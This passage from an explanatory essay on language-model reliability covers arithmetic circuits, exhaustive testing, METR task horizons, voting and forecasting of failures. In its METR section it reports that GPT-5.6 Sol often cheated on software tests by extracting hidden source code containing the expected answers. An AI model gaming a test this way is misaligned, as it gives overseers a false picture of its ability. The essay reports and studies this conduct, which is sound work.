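| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
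| Total, if all count equally | 5 | 1.395 |

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network. It did no better than chance without the five key frequencies, but slightly better than before without the other 95 per cent of frequencies. When they replaced the network's final scores with a weighted sum of the cosines, the error on unseen questions fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, which showed that the network was a slightly noisy version of an exact method.

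Later work extends the finding to other tasks and networks. For multiplication modulo a prime, earlier researchers had found a mixture of all frequencies, which suggested a less orderly method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this mixture to the use of a mathematical tool suited to addition. A tool suited to multiplication shows that the network converts multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, the network can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the trigonometric method in a network that generates images. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews experiments in which different training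 settings produced different mechanisms for the same task.

These networks show that learning from examples can produce more than lookup. They are weaker evidence about inputs outside the training distribution. In the experiment with 113 numbers, only the combinations were new to the network, and it cannot take the number 114 as input. An accuracy of nearly 100 per cent also does not guarantee that every answer is correct. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, report that they fully verified a transformer that adds multi-digit whole numbers, including rare cases. But they built it for the purpose, following a mathematical specification, whereas language models learn arithmetic from general text.

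### How language models add

Researchers use activation patching to find which parts of a language model do arithmetic. They run the model on one sum, replace some of its internal numbers with those recorded while it worked on a different sum, and see how the answer changes.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four models, including two sizes of Llama 3, do arithmetic. In the smaller Llama, about 200 neurons (single units of the network) in each of the middle and later layers, or about 1.5 per cent of each layer, were enough for correct answers. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. During 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as whether the first number is even. Enough rough rules together can give an exact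 answer. For example, one rule favouring results from 150 to 180 and another favouring results ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and a third favouring results below 165 would leave only 158.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to patterns of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the sums that fit it fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 points. Accuracy on other sums fell less. They conclude that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization" but a "bag of heuristics". In another of the models, Pythia-6.9B, they found that these heuristics built up gradually during training. Unlike the small network that learned to add modulo 113, Pythia-6.9B showed no sign of replacing one method with another.

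Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something closer to the clock method in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama answered 98.0 per cent correctly, GPT-J 80.5 per cent and Pythia 77.2 per cent. The models represent each number roughly as a helix that combines a line with several circles. The position along the line gives the number's rough size. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, so the position on the circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit.

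In GPT-J, a small group of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices for the two numbers to the last token of the prompt. These heads retrieve the numbers to be added rather than a similar sum. Layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the total, and later layers convert it into an answer. As a test, the researchers changed the first number in a sum and patched in a helix fitted to the original number. This raised the original answer's score by 7.21, nearly as much as patching in the real internal values (8.34). But they could not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices, so it remains a hypothesis that the model uses trigonometric identities at that step.

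The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. If a layer works with a circle of ten numbers, one would expect it to contain neurons that respond to results ending in 8. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features are one part of the mechanism, but not all of it. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75 per cent of its performance, so other rules may also contribute. GPT-J also gets almost a fifth of these sums wrong, though a clock method would make no mistakes if the model carried it out exactly.

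Anthropic studied addition in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its method, introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces parts of the network with more interpretable parts that imitate them, then follows the calculation through this replacement. The results therefore depend on how accurate the imitation is. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the total is near 92. Another uses the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1 instead of these two paths. Saba's complaint that such systems can't explain their own calculations seems right in this case.

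However, the model uses the same memorised fact in very different contexts. In one, a citation of volume 36 of a journal that began around 1960, the model had to predict the year, 1995. The component for 6 + 9 was active there too, and when the researchers replaced it with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. So the model does use lookup, but it looks up an entry in the addition table for single digits and applies it to whatever numbers are in the context. This is more general than finding a similar citation, but less general than a rule proved for all m and n.

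All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and in most of these experiments they had to answer in a single step. Newer models often call a calculator or write out their working, which can turn a long addition into a series of short ones. The experiments don't measure how reliable these methods are.

### Sensitivity to the wording and to the answer

If a model combines rough evidence from the prompt with expectations from its training text, it should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. McCoy and colleagues tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) by having GPT-4 decode messages in a simple cipher. The decoding rule was always the same, but GPT-4 succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the decoded message was a probable sequence of words and 13 per cent of the time when it was an improbable one.

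Suppose the coded letters favour the correct message over a similar one by 10 to 1, but the similar one is 100 times as common in ordinary text. A system that takes both into account will favour the wrong message by 10 to 1. A program that only applied the cipher's rule would do equally well on common and uncommon messages. When the same group tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, o1 did much better than earlier models but still had more trouble with improbable answers than with probable ones.

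Mirzadeh and colleagues looked for a similar weakness in mathematics with *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned school-level word problems into templates so that they could vary the names and numbers but keep the method of solution the same. Changing the numbers reduced accuracy more than changing only the names did. Adding an irrelevant remark to the problem reduced accuracy by up to 65 per cent. A drop that large is not due to chance, but the small drops are hard to interpret, because a model that answers 90 per cent of questions correctly will vary by about 3 points between sets of 100 questions by chance alone.

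These figures don't show how often a model from 2026 will fail, since the models tested date from 2023 and 2024. The tendency may well persist in a weaker form, because the first stage of training still rewards a model for predicting common text. A successful test with one set of words and numbers is therefore only partial evidence that the model will answer correctly with another.

### "Always fail" and the results of 2026

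ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles meant to test whether a system can handle something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. ARC Prize, which runs the test, doesn't publish the puzzles it uses for official scores, so that developers can't train on them. In July 2026, ARC Prize verified a score of 92.5 per cent.

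If these puzzles lie outside the training distribution, Saba's claim that neural networks always fail there is false. One could reply that they lie inside it, because developers can train on the published puzzles and imitations of them. This may be partly true, but it makes the claim hard to test. We have an exact list of the training questions for the network that learned to add modulo 113, but outsiders don't have the training data for commercial language models, and there is no agreed standard for how different a question must be to fall outside that data. If a model's failure on a question is the only evidence that the question is outside, Saba's claim can't be proved wrong or used to predict failures.

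The score doesn't show how the system solved the puzzles, either. Saba's two imaginary machines both print 21, so a test that records only the answers can't distinguish them. With a score of 92.5 per cent, the system also got about one puzzle in 13 wrong. Even a perfect score wouldn't rule out an error that occurs once in 100,000 questions, because the test is far too short to reveal it.

Nobody has found a short list of cases that would rule out such errors in a language model, the way eight cases do for the binary adder. In the smaller Llama 3, the answer to a subtraction depends on small contributions from about 3,200 important neurons. Nikankin and colleagues found that sums this model got wrong had more relevant neurons than sums it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. Counting the relevant neurons therefore wouldn't identify the sums the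 model is likely to get wrong. To learn how much support the correct answer will get, someone has to run the model on that sum.

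## Error rates over many inputs and many steps

The open language models Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B both get 98.6 per cent of the products from 1 × 1 to 99 × 99 right. The smaller model makes its first mistake when one of the numbers reaches 34, and the larger one when a number reaches 43. Average accuracy doesn't show this difference because it doesn't depend on where the errors fall. Someone who has to rely on every answer in a range needs to know whether the range contains any errors.

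### The zero-error horizon

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, proposes a measure of this, the zero-error horizon. It applies to one model, one task and one prompt. Let Tₙ be the set of all problems up to size n, and C the set of problems that the model answers correctly with greedy decoding. Then

zero-error horizon = max{n : Tₙ ⊆ C}

This is the largest size up to which the model makes no mistakes. To find it, a program asks every question of size 1, then every question of size 2, and so on until it gets a wrong answer. The size of a multiplication is the larger of its two numbers, and the size of a string is its length. Sato measured GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, on four tasks:

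| Task | Horizon | A failure one size up | Correct answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two numbers | 126 | 127 × 82 | 10414 | 10314 |
| Say whether the number of 1s is odd (1) or even (0) | 4 | 11000 | 0 | 1 |
| Say whether parentheses are balanced | 10 | ((((()))))) | No | Yes |
| Find the fewest colours that keep joined points different | 4 | Five points, four lines | 2 | 3 |

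The string of parentheses has five that open and six that close. No string with an odd number of parentheses can balance.

The multiplication prompt was the bare expression with the instruction "Answer with only the integer." GPT-5.2 had no calculator or other tool. Sato also tried the parentheses example in the web interface with GPT-5.2-Thinking, which reasons before it answers. Its answers varied, but it often called the string balanced. There seems to be no published retest on later models, and some may well get these examples right.

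Within its horizon, a model has passed every possible test, just as the binary adder passes all eight of its cases. GPT-5.2 got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right. This result holds only for the exact prompt. When Sato worded the multiplication question in five ways, the horizon of Qwen2.5-14B ranged from 26 to 43, so Sato suggests using the lowest value where safety matters. The definition also assumes that greedy decoding always gives the same answer, which companies that host models don't promise.

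Exhaustive testing soon takes too much computation. There are 30 strings of up to four binary digits, but about two billion of up to 30 digits. Sato made the calculation up to about ten times faster by sharing work between similar questions, but concludes that larger ranges will probably need mathematical proof.

The measure is also very sensitive. A single new mistake at size 10 would reduce a horizon of 100 to 9, so the measure is good for detecting new mistakes but poor for ranking two models that are about equally accurate.

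### What the Qwen errors suggest

Sato tested seven Qwen2.5 models on the 9,801 products up to 99 × 99. The last column of the table gives the share of wrong answers that were off by a multiple of ten, up to 100.

| Parameters (weights) | Accuracy | Zero-error horizon | Errors off by a multiple of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 55.0% | 0 | 58% |
| 1.5 billion | 75.9% | 20 | 78% |
| 3 billion | 79.3% | 15 | 76% |
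| 7 billion | 93.2% | 22 | 84% |
| 14 billion | 97.1% | 26 | 87% |
| 32 billion | 98.6% | 33 | 86% |
| 72 billion | 98.6% | 42 | 90% |

The smallest model answered 2 for 1 × 1. The 32-billion-parameter model's first error was more like a human slip. It answered 1006 instead of 986 for 34 × 29.

The 72-billion-parameter model made none of its 141 errors on the 1,764 products up to 42 × 42. If the errors were scattered at random, the chance of this would be less than one in ten billion, so they must concentrate among the larger numbers. According to Sato, this would be expected if larger models rely less on memorised products and more on a procedure. In support of this explanation, the correlation between how often a product appears in a large collection of web text and whether the model gets it right falls from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest.

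The evidence counts against simple lookup, but it doesn't show that the models do long multiplication. An answer that is off by 20 still has the right last digit, and a model could get that digit from one of the separate rules of thumb that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3.

### Errors over many steps

Many tasks require a long series of correct steps. If each step fails with probability ε, independently of the others, and any failure ruins the result, the chance of completing n steps is

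(1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ e^(−εn)

A model that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time completes 1,000 steps without error in about 37 per cent of attempts. To do so in 99 per cent of attempts, it needs an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step.

| Errors per step | Success over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | practically 0 |
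| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.9999% | 99.999% | 99% |

Real tasks can go better or worse than this. A model that writes software can run it, find a mistake and fix it, so not every error makes the task fail. But an error that stays in the text can cause more errors later.

METR, a research nonprofit, measures how the success rate of AI agents, which are language models that can use tools over many steps, falls as tasks get longer. Most of its tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled professionals first do most of the tasks, to establish how long each one takes a person. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which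 the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success, and the 80 per cent horizon is defined in the same way.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes. METR (2026) then introduced a larger set, which raised the first figure by 11 per cent, and in March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

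| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes (24 to 109) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9 to 11.6) | 90 minutes (52 to 159) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6 to 6.7) |

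If the risk of a fatal error were the same in every minute of a task, the 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, because 0.5 to the power of 0.32 is 0.8. In the table, the ratio is between a tenth and a quarter. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50 per cent horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 50 per cent figure therefore estimates the chance of success when only a task's length is known, and for most of these tasks it is not the chance that a second attempt will succeed.

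Even an 80 per cent success rate is far below what people expect of a calculator, but METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result substantially.

Recent models are also too capable for the test to measure reliably. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50 per cent horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR endorses neither figure. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are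 improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described such capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours is therefore the highest 80 per cent figure in the October data, and newer models have no such figure.

### What a clean run of tests proves

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. A system with failure rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). When p is 3/n, this is about e⁻³, or just under 5 per cent, so a system with a higher failure rate would pass every test less than one time in twenty. The bound is 1 per cent after 300 tests without a failure, and reaching a bound of one in a billion takes about three billion such tests.

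In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that aircraft and other systems on which lives depend have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers would have to run one copy for about 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, before they could expect to see a failure.

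Engineers usually fix the faults they find, so Butler and Finelli also asked whether this improvement could justify more confidence. They took data from six programs in which the failure rate had fallen with each fix and assumed the trend would continue. To reach the required rate, testers would still have needed between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last fault.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

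Three billion tests are easier to run on a language model than on an aircraft. If each answer took a second, 1,000 machines could produce all three billion in about five weeks. But testing also requires knowing which answers are right. A calculator can supply the right answers for multiplication, but a lawyer would have to work out each answer to a legal question.

### When the inputs change

A deterministic program is either right or wrong on each input. Butler and Finelli explain that the randomness in its failures comes from the stream of inputs it happens to receive. The 3/n bound therefore applies to a program together with a particular stream, and the same program can have a very different failure rate on another stream.

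In Sato's data, for example, Qwen2.5-7B makes no mistakes on products up to 22 × 22. A tester who drew a million random products from that range would see no failures and could correctly bound the failure rate there at 3 in a million. But if customers then used the model for products up to 99 × 99, about 7 per cent of the answers would be wrong.

Testing can sometimes still bound the failure rate when the inputs change. If no input is more than c times as common in use as it was in testing, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in testing, so the bound rises from 3/n to 3c/n. A company that expects one type of question to become ten times as common can allow for this by running ten times as many tests. But no value of c is large enough for an input that never came up in the testers' stream.

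The Miller–Rabin bound of 4⁻ᵏ still holds if someone deliberately looks for inputs that cause failures, but the 3/n bound may not, because it only limits the average error rate over the inputs.

### Voting

If a single answer isn't reliable enough, a system can ask several times and take the majority. With three independent answers, each wrong with probability p, at least two are wrong with probability

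3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.01, this is 0.000298, so voting reduces an error rate of 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Language models that try to write out the whole solution usually fail beyond five or six disks.

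Meyerson and colleagues instead made a separate request for every move. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the new position. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

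1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The model, gpt-4.1-mini, made an error in roughly one answer in 1,000. At exactly that rate, the formula gives the following chances of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | practically 0 |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

With a required lead of k = 3 votes, the system solved the puzzle without error. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a little more voting at each step.

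Dividing the task into single moves was essential. If one request covers many moves, two correct answers must agree on all of them, and the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per request. The system also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, because they were more often wrong. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong.

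This is strong evidence that compounding errors don't have to limit the length of a task. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and a short ordinary program can solve the same puzzle. They acknowledge both points and say they wanted to test how well models carry out a plan, not whether the models can devise one. A task like drafting a contract may not divide into small steps that each have one recognisable right answer. Even if it does, the right answer must be more probable than any wrong one at every step, because one error spoils the result.

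### When the errors coincide

The calculation for three votes assumes independent errors. An average error rate of 1 per cent could mean that every question has a 1 per cent chance of a wrong answer, in which case voting reduces the rate to 0.03 per cent. It could also mean that the model always gets the same one question in a hundred wrong. Then all three votes are wrong on that question, and the error rate stays at 1 per cent.

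Before their main experiment, Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves, and found none that it got wrong both times. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that fewer than about 3 moves in 10,000 have shared errors, which would still allow some 300 in the whole puzzle. If errors were independent, the first two votes in the full run should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The researchers found many more when they counted long and badly formatted answers as votes. Discarding those answers removed some of the shared errors, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting. They found no apparent reason why a few moves were so much harder for the model, and suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models.

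Engineers had encountered the same problem with programs written by people. In the 1980s, some hoped to make software safe by having separate teams write versions of a program from one specification and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in 1986 with 27 versions and a million inputs. As Butler and Finelli report, the versions failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Other researchers confirmed the result, though some disputed how much such experiments could show. If separate teams make the same mistakes, there is even less reason to expect repeated runs of one model to fail independently, since they all use the same weights.

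Butler and Finelli calculated the effect of this assumption for three versions that each run once a second and fail once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, the voting system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 0 to about 1 in 100.

Testing cannot show whether versions of a very reliable system fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. This is about a thousand times as often as independence predicts, but a 100-year test would probably not include a single joint failure. Butler and Finelli therefore concluded that experiments cannot show whether voting or formal proof makes such a system safer, and that engineers have to choose between them on other grounds.

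## Forecasting which answers will be right, and withholding the rest

Someone who knows that Qwen2.5-7B makes no mistakes on products up to 22 × 22 can use the model for those and a calculator for the rest. The model's average error rate alone wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't show which answers to distrust.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the term *validity envelope* for the range of conditions in which a system predictably works. It proposes forecasting whether an output will be valid, meaning correct, safe or acceptable by some other measure, rather than the output itself. A *base system* does the work, such as driving a car or answering a question. A second system, the *alt system*, estimates the probability that the base system's output will be valid, and it can use information that the base system doesn't have.

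### What makes a system predictable

The six imaginary driving systems with the same 62.5 per cent average differ in how much an alt system needs to know. A's failures depend on how winding the road is and B's on the fog, while C and D depend on both and E and F follow no simple pattern. A forecaster that knows only the shape of the road can predict A's failures well but not B's. Predictability therefore depends on the forecaster as well as on the system, and the paper defines unpredictability as the error of the best forecaster available:

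unpredictability = min E[(f(x) − v)²], over all forecasters f in F

F is the set of forecasters that someone can feasibly build, x is the information the forecaster has about the task, and f(x) is its forecast. The outcome v is 1 if the output is valid and 0 if not. The Brier score is the average squared error, (f(x) − v)². A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. If the base system is random, even the best forecaster can't reach 0. For an output that is valid 70 per cent of the time by chance, the best forecast is 0.7, which scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average.

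A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so a buyer has to consider accuracy too. But a less accurate system can be the better choice if users can tell when it will fail.

### Separate models as forecasters

An alt system can be much simpler than the system it forecasts. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports a 2022 experiment in which Zhou and colleagues had four versions of GPT-3 reformat data from sources such as forms and spreadsheets. They trained a random forest, a method that combines many small decision trees, to forecast which tasks each version would get right. Its inputs included features of the task, model size and the number of worked examples in the prompt. The table compares its Brier scores with those of GPT-3's own confidence estimates. The last column gives the score for always forecasting the model's average accuracy.

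| GPT-3 version (parameters) | Accuracy | GPT-3's own estimates | Random forest | Average accuracy as the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 52.4% | 0.122 | 0.144 | 0.249 |
| 1.3 billion | 58.0% | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.244 |
| 6.7 billion | 62.5% | 0.108 | 0.130 | 0.234 |
| 175 billion | 68.9% | 0.096 | 0.125 | 0.214 |

Both kinds of forecast were much better than the average. Some of the improvement was easy to get, because accuracy varied widely with the number of examples in the prompt. GPT-3's own estimates were slightly better than the random forest's, but they required running GPT-3 on every task.

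The researchers then rejected every task to which the random forest gave less than a 1 per cent chance of success. This avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost only 1.5 per cent of the correct answers. Accuracy on the remaining tasks rose from 55.2 to 69.2 per cent, so nearly a third of the answers users would have received were still wrong.

Researchers call a forecaster of this kind an assessor. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predictability, defines it as a function that estimates the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, without seeing the model's output. It can't use the correct answer either, because anyone who had that would not need the model. A newly released model has no record of successes and failures for an assessor to learn from. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) proposes testing the new model on a small number of questions and using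 the results to predict its success on others.

### Where people expect errors

People forecast informally whenever they decide what to ask a chatbot. A 2024 study in *Nature* by Zhou and colleagues compared the errors of GPT and LLaMA models with how difficult people thought each question was. According to the summary in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, these human estimates of difficulty predicted the models' performance well. But people made poor use of them when they had to spot and reject wrong answers. The researchers suggested that developers penalise errors on easy questions more heavily in training, and train models to abstain from questions beyond them.

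The models in that study are now old, but the difference between the two findings still matters. A person may correctly judge a question to be hard and still accept a fluent wrong answer to it. An automatic forecaster could use the same information more consistently.

Later work replaced the single estimate of difficulty with a profile. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced 18 scales for what a task demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and spatial reasoning. In *Scales++* (2025), which uses 16 of these scales, GPT-4o follows a detailed rubric to rate each task from 0 to 5 on each scale. A model's past results give a profile of its abilities, which a forecaster can compare with the demands of a new task. For example, a model might nearly always succeed at level 2 in quantitative reasoning and usually fail at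 level 4. It would probably fail a tax question rated 4 on that scale, even if it knows the relevant law.

This method can handle a question that no model has tried, unlike older statistical methods, which estimate a question's difficulty from how earlier models did on it. However, its forecasts also depend on GPT-4o rating the question correctly.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

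Some failures are so harmful that a company wants to know whether they will happen even once in millions of requests. Running n tests without a failure bounds the average failure rate at about 3/n, but this treats each test as either passed or failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring the probability that a given query produces the harmful output on each attempt. Two queries may both be refused in testing, even though one would produce the harmful output once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a billion.

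Most of the danger comes from the riskiest queries, so the method extrapolates from those. Let pₙ be the level of risk that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, Jones and colleagues assume that

−ln pₙ = K × n^(−c)

where K and c are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest queries in the test. In an invented example, the riskiest query in 10 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 100 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of queries rises tenfold, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the riskiest query in 1,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 10,000. A test of 100 queries would almost certainly have looked clean.

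The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 automatically written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, including tests of only 100 queries, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence, and this happened 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

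Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. In a smaller, more realistic experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each query and looked for a revealing keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

A deployment can also be dangerous even if no single query is risky. If users send a million queries and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is about 63 per cent.

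The forecasts assume that users' queries resemble the test queries, but an attacker may adapt to the model's refusals. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. A fit to ten values is also sensitive to which queries are in the test. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied failures too rare to find by random sampling. In small models, they got better estimates by searching for inputs that cause the rare output than by extrapolating from the network's internal numbers.

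### Forecasts from the model itself

Language models already produce probabilities, so the obvious way to forecast whether an answer will be right is to use the model's own estimate. These estimates are useful if they are *calibrated*, which means, for example, that answers given a probability of 70 per cent are right about 70 per cent of the time. Pretraining, the first stage of training, tends to produce calibrated models. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

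*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) suggests that overconfidence persists. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA test, and stated in the prompt how much credit the model would get for abstaining. If abstaining earns 75 per cent of the credit for a right answer, a model scores best on average by answering only when its answer is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

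The models abstained more often when the credit for it was higher, but not often enough. At both 75 and 90 per cent, all four would have scored higher by abstaining from every question, so fewer than 75 per cent of their answers were right in the first condition and fewer than 90 per cent in the second. The test covers only one kind of question, and the researchers didn't tune the default settings. Still, it shows that developers can't rely on an instruction such as "answer only if you are 90 per cent sure" to produce 90 per cent accuracy.

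### Why a model trained on true text still makes things up

A *hallucination* is a plausible falsehood that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining makes such errors likely and that the usual methods of grading models then reward them. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

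Their argument about pretraining compares writing true statements with recognising them. Let V be the set of valid plausible texts, E the set of false ones, and |V| and |E| their sizes. Someone can use a language model to classify texts by calling a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Let m be the share of mistakes this classifier makes when half the texts come from the training distribution and half are random members of E. Then

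error rate of the model ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold. To see why, note that 2m is the sum of two shares: the false texts above the threshold and the training texts at or below it. Each false text above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the model generates these texts at least as often as their share of E. If the model is calibrated, training texts fall at or below the threshold as often as its own outputs do. Those outputs are either false or among the valid texts, which number at most |V| and have a probability of at most 1/|E| each. Adding these limits gives the formula.

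Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can recognise nearly all mistakes, which makes m small, and the bound then allows a low error rate. Birthdays follow no pattern, so when someone's birthday is missing from the training text, the 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the right one.

The theory also gives an estimate of how often this happens. If we remove one randomly chosen fact from the training text, it is missing altogether only if it appeared once. The share of facts that appear exactly once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new to the model, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala's earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) reached a similar result for a setting without prompts or the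 option to abstain.

The guaranteed minimum error rate can be well below 20 per cent, because the full theorem subtracts several terms from that figure, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, the minimum is only about 8 per cent with a million examples and about 18 per cent with 100 million.

The theorem also requires facts to be arbitrary and independent of each other. A person's nationality isn't arbitrary if a model can often guess it from the name. The theorem assumes, too, that the training text contains no errors and that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Kalai and colleagues accept that these two conditions are unrealistic, but expect real models to make more errors as a result.

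A finished product can still avoid hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and reply "I don't know" to all others. By their theorem, such a program must be poorly calibrated as a model of text. Later stages of training can similarly teach a language model to abstain where it would guess after pretraining alone.

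### How grading rewards guessing

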